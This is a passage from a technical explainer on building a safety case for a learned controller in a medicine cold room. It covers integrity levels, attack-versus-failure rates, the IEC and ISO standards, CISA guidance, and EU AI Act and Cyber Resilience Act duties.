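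After the experiment, the researchers compared two learning methods in simulation, with more settings to choose from. The original method chose from 48 combinations and took about 300 rounds of training to find a good but suboptimal strategy. A method with continuous outputs needed fewer than 40 rounds and gave better comfort with less energy. This weakens the case for discrete actions when there are many choices, though the cold room needs only a few. The researchers did not run the new controller in FLEXLAB, so it is not known whether it would have handled the hot day.

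## Building the safety case and finding what it leaves unproved

The tests give separate results, such as how quickly a cut-out trips or how cold the room gets on a simulated night. A safety case combines them into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The top claim for the cold room could be that, while the learned controller chooses the setpoint, the medicines stay between 2 and 8 °C or staff move them in time, even if an attacker does anything described in the two threat statements.

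Several smaller claims support this one, and each rests on an assumption that could be false. In a method called Assurance 2.0, engineers look for such weak points and record them as "defeaters". *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies this method to cars.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat it if false |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the heaters on does no more harm than stopping the refrigeration | Wiring diagram, trip test every year | Nobody has bypassed the cut-out to finish a repair |
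| Hard-wired thermostats hold the room at about 2.5 to 6.5 °C if someone hijacks the controller | Live test with the controller set to 12 °C, then to constant cooling | The compressor works and has power |
| The two-sensor check detects harmful offsets in time | A 1.5 K offset added to the live reading raises the alarm after five readings | The attacker cannot reach both sensors |
| Offsets too small to detect do no harm | Search for the worst undetected attack on the learned controller | The real room behaves like the simulated one |
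| A technician fixes a breakdown within 80 minutes | Unannounced drills at night | The room warms no faster than calculated |
| Retraining does not weaken the controller or the detector | Approval records, results on the protected reference set | The vendor cannot install a new model remotely |

Combining the claims can expose a problem that none of them shows alone. The setpoint limit allows up to 5 °C, an undetected offset can add 0.5 °C, and the compressor's normal swing adds another 0.5 °C. If the refrigeration broke down when all three were at their maximum, the room would start at 6 °C and pass 8 °C after 10 × ln(18/16) hours, or 71 minutes, but the technician needs 80 minutes. Lowering the top of the setpoint range to 4.5 °C raises the time to 87 minutes.

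The seven spare minutes disappear if the surroundings get warmer than about 25.5 °C, or if the stock runs so low that the time constant falls below 9.2 hours. The owner could keep bottles of water on the empty shelves to help keep the time constant up. The safety case should name the person who checks the stock level and the temperature outside the room.

The safety argument against the first attacker, who can change every software limit, depends mostly on the thermostats. If the software lost control of the temperature once a year and the thermostats failed to act one time in a hundred, the stock would spoil about once a century. If the software lost control every month, the stock would spoil about once every eight years.

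### Integrity levels and the 342-year test

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment acting correctly. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and each level limits how often a function may fail dangerously. For a function needed no more than once a year, such as the heater cut-out, the limit is on the probability that it fails dangerously each time it is needed. For a function needed more often or continuously, the limit is on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

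| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed to show the hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in a million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,200 years |

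The last column comes from a short calculation. If failures happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the test has to run until a failure-free result would be only 5% likely:

$$T=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For one dangerous failure per million hours, T is about 3 million hours, or 342 years. A single failure during that time would raise T to about 4.7 million hours.

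Running 100 identical cold rooms would cut the test to three and a half years, but only if the rooms failed independently. A flaw in their shared software breaks that condition, because one attack can hit all 100 on the same night.

The heater cut-out is much easier to test. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 times, a technician needs 299 successful trips in a row, or about 50 hours' work at ten minutes each. Those trips don't show how the cut-out will behave after five years of frost, so it also needs regular testing. If it develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average and the technician tests it every year, it will be faulty about 0.5% of the time. With a test every five years, that rises to 2.5%.

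Waiting 342 years for software is impractical. The standard instead grades the methods that developers use to avoid and control faults, according to the draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*. This works reasonably well when an engineer can trace each requirement to particular lines of code. But a neural network's response to a low reading depends on thousands of parameters, so an engineer can't trace it to particular lines.

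### Why an attack rate is not a failure rate

The formula is valid only if the future resembles the test period, which is a poor assumption about attackers. Suppose nobody had attacked the refrigeration of France's roughly 10,000 supermarkets in the ten years before October 2026. That would be 876 million hours without an attack, enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 3.4 per billion hours. At that rate, the chance of an attack on any of the supermarkets on a given night would be about one in 2,400, yet the attackers reached about 700 food businesses in one night.

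Attackers can also choose the conditions. The learned controller might fail only when its reading is 1.5 K too low, a defrost has just ended and the surroundings are unusually warm. These conditions might coincide by chance once in 10 million hours, which would be an excellent failure rate in the table. An attacker with a transmitter can wait for a hot afternoon and send the false reading just after a defrost.

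A safety case can still use failure rates for broken relays and worn contacts. For attacks, the owner should state what happens if one occurs, without multiplying the result by a guessed probability. Even the once-a-century figure above assumes that the thermostats fail independently of the software, so it doesn't hold if an attacker can disable both.

### What the standards ask for and omit

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

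The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* requires engineers to consider hostile acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves the precautions that stop intruders to other standards. The draft also allows engineers to use the standard to protect equipment or products as well as people, so the owner could apply it to the medicines. Simple devices may be exempt from some requirements, which would probably help with a thermostat.

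IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. It requires the owner to divide the network into zones, control the connections between them and set a target security level for each zone. The levels run from 1, for accidental or casual misuse, to 4, for a sophisticated attacker with extensive resources. Because these levels describe attackers, they can't be converted into the failure rates used in IEC 61508.

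IEC 62443-3-3 (2013) includes two requirements that suit the cold room well. Control systems must validate their inputs, and they must be able to put their outputs into a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. Input validation would reject a setpoint of 150 °C but accept a reading that is 1.5 K too high, and the standard gives no method for measuring how a learned model responds to such a reading.

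ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) deals with AI more directly. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, such as the cold room's cut-outs. It is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements.

It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can check leaf by leaf might qualify as Class I, while a neural network controller would probably be in Class II or III.

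TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will turn this into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers terminology, risk factors, processes and architectures, and is for use with existing functional safety standards. The proposal published by BSI offers only "general considerations" on how security threats affect safety. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

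The new IEC 61508 will depend on TS 22440. Its draft first part applies to Class I software and, when combined with TS 22440, to Class II software. It lets engineers assign an integrity level to the hardware that runs Class III software but gives no way to assign one to the software itself. The draft third part mentions Class III alongside Class II without explaining how to treat it, so the two drafts aren't quite consistent.

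### The joint guidance of December 2025

In guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies warned that AI "may not be reliable enough" to make critical industrial decisions independently. They warned more strongly against AI making safety decisions, but they gave language models as the example, and the warning follows a remark about invented answers. The guidance is therefore more qualified than the ban on AI in safety decisions that it is often reduced to.

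One table in the guidance lists "maintaining a known safe state" among the tasks for which some modern industrial controllers use small pre-trained models. The agencies present this as an example of current use rather than a recommendation, but it's hard to reconcile with a complete ban.

Under the guidance, humans are responsible for functional safety whatever tools they use, and operators should first check whether an established technology would do the job. If they use AI, they should set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional control, and cover the AI's possible failures in their existing safety and incident procedures. For the cold room, those thresholds could be the temperatures at which the monitor hands control to the fallback controller.

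CISA and its partners also acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants. Their guidance is voluntary and includes no numerical test or pass mark.

### When EU law treats building equipment as high-risk

The main technical duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, postponing those duties and changing the definition of a safety component. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

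Building equipment can become high-risk by two routes. One covers products under certain EU safety laws, including those on lifts and gas appliances. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need a third-party assessment. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* stresses that both conditions must hold. The duties for this route start on 2 August 2028.

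The other route covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties start on 2 December 2027. The AI Act's preamble gives fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres as an example, so a learned model that protects a district heating plant from overpressure might also count. The preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so a detector that only looks for network intrusions would not count.

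A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger property or people's health and safety. A supplier can't avoid the rules just by calling a product an energy optimiser. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which apply this test. The draft covers systems that time lift doors. It also covers software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance, because a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion. It does not cover most comfort and energy-saving products for homes.

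Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that human approval doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category under the same draft, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The draft also assesses linked AI systems as a whole, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting one safety function among several agents.

The cold room's controller probably isn't high-risk by either route. Refrigeration plant generally counts as machinery, which the Omnibus moved to a list of products that follow their own safety law. The Commission has to add AI requirements to that law that apply by 2 August 2028, but it hasn't yet decided what they will be. A single medicine store is also unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, even though a failure there could hurt patients.

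### Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 is the part of the AI Act most relevant to this subject. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Backup and fail-safe plans can count towards robustness, which suits a design with independent limits.

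The article sets no perturbation budget or required success rate. A supplier could test 1% offsets on one sensor and argue that this was appropriate, while a more cautious competitor tested 4% offsets on every sensor. Technical standards should narrow this gap, but the EU gave their delay as one reason for postponing the duties.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies more widely, covering most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device. Under the 2024 text, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and include handling vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases, although building controllers often stay in use for much longer.

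Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. An owner should ask for the evidence behind that declaration and check that it includes tests with false sensor readings, because secure updates and strong passwords don't show how a controller responds to an offset in those readings.

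### Robustness scores, certificates and integrity levels

No accepted method converts a robustness score into an integrity level. The score depends on which attacks the tester included. Suppose the cold room's medicines survive 99% of 10,000 simulated attacks. If each attack counted as a demand, that would be one failure in 100 demands, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Adding 10,000 weak attacks that all fail would halve the apparent failure rate without changing the controller, and a real attacker would use one of the 100 attacks that worked.

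Even on the generous assumption that each attacked picture counts as one demand, the best image classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard would fail on about one in four demands, whereas SIL 1 allows failure on fewer than one in ten.

Certificates provide stronger evidence for a narrower claim. A certificate might prove that no false reading within 1.5 K of the true value changes the controller's action at a given moment. It does not cover an attacker who writes a new setpoint, replaces the model file or shifts the reading by 1.6 K. The certificate belongs under the safety case's claim about small offsets, alongside the sensor measurements that support the 1.5 K limit. If a better transmitter doubles the possible offset, the proof is still correct but no longer covers every offset the attacker can produce.

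### Models that change after approval

All this evidence applies to only one version of the model. If the owner retrains every three months, each version runs for about 2,190 hours. By the formula above, that much failure-free running shows only that dangerous failures happen less often than about once a month. Records from earlier versions may offer some reassurance, but retraining can change the behaviour they describe.

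The safety case should therefore identify the model by a cryptographic fingerprint of its file, and the controller should load only that file. The detector's retraining procedure takes five or six weeks. If the controller went through the same procedure, monthly retraining would produce the next candidate before anyone had approved the previous one. Retraining twice a year would leave time for the tests.

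Under the EU's Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before the new duties start can stay in use without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. A supplier might therefore avoid a redesign that would make an old model more robust, because it would trigger the full set of duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

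The AI Act allows for models that keep learning. Planned changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider described them in the original assessment. For the cold room, the provider could specify that retraining may change how the controller selects between 4 and 4.5 °C, but never its permitted setpoints or the tests it has to pass.

### Responsibility split among four parties

The cold room's safety case depends on decisions by people who may never meet.

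| Party | What it controls | How it could defeat the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Budget, contracts and accepted risk | Buys a maintenance contract with a four-hour response |
| Operator | Alarm thresholds and daily procedures | Raises a threshold after a week of false alarms |
| Installer | Wiring, networks and command priorities | Connects both sensors to the same controller |
| Vendor | The model, its training and its updates | Installs a new version that nobody on site has tested |

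Each of these decisions could seem reasonable to the person making it, since the installer saves a cable and the vendor fixes a bug. One person therefore needs the authority to stop the learned controller when an assumption no longer holds. That person should usually work for the owner or operator, because the vendor can't see whether the shelves are half empty.

Contracts can cover part of the problem. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask where a product contains AI and where the vendor hosts the model. They also want vendors to disclose signs that the AI can take inappropriate action, and they want operators to be able to switch AI features off. For the cold room, the contract should also give the owner advance notice of every update and the right to refuse it.

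Under the AI Act, an owner who uses an ordinary energy optimiser in a way that makes it high-risk replaces the original provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to supply documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless that provider clearly specified, for example in the manual, that nobody may turn the product into a high-risk system. The owner could then have the legal duties without the information needed to meet them.

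### Whether to keep learned models out of safety functions

The case for keeping learned models out of the cold room is very strong. A thermostat is enough, a technician can test it in ten minutes, and it needs no training data or updates. If it works by the expansion of gas in a bulb, it has no amplifier for a transmitter to disturb. A learned model would need evidence that nobody knows how to produce, and it would have no obvious benefit for the medicines.

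The argument is weaker where no simple device works well. In a tall atrium, smoke can cool and spread before it reaches detectors on the ceiling, so a camera with a learned model may detect a fire earlier. Banning the camera because nobody can assign it an integrity level would leave the building with slower detection. Attackers might fool the camera, but if it can raise an alarm and not cancel one, the ceiling detectors still work.

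A blanket ban also depends on where someone draws the boundary of a safety function. The cold room's learned controller is formally outside that boundary, but it affects how often the thermostats have to act. An owner who had complied with the ban might wrongly conclude that the controller needed no testing. The word "learned" also covers both short decision trees and neural networks.

A rule about what a learned model may do seems better than one about how it was made. The rule could allow a model to add a protective action but never to block or delay one from a conventional device. This would permit the atrium camera but forbid a model that screens out alarms from smoke detectors.

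The rule works only if the added action is harmless when the model is wrong. An unnecessary fire alarm is a nuisance, though repeated false alarms teach people to ignore the alarm. Running the cold room's compressor without a break freezes the stock, and stopping an isolation room's extract fan can push contaminated air into the corridor. For those functions, a learned model could cause harm even if it can only add protection, so the conventional limits have to apply to its protective actions too.
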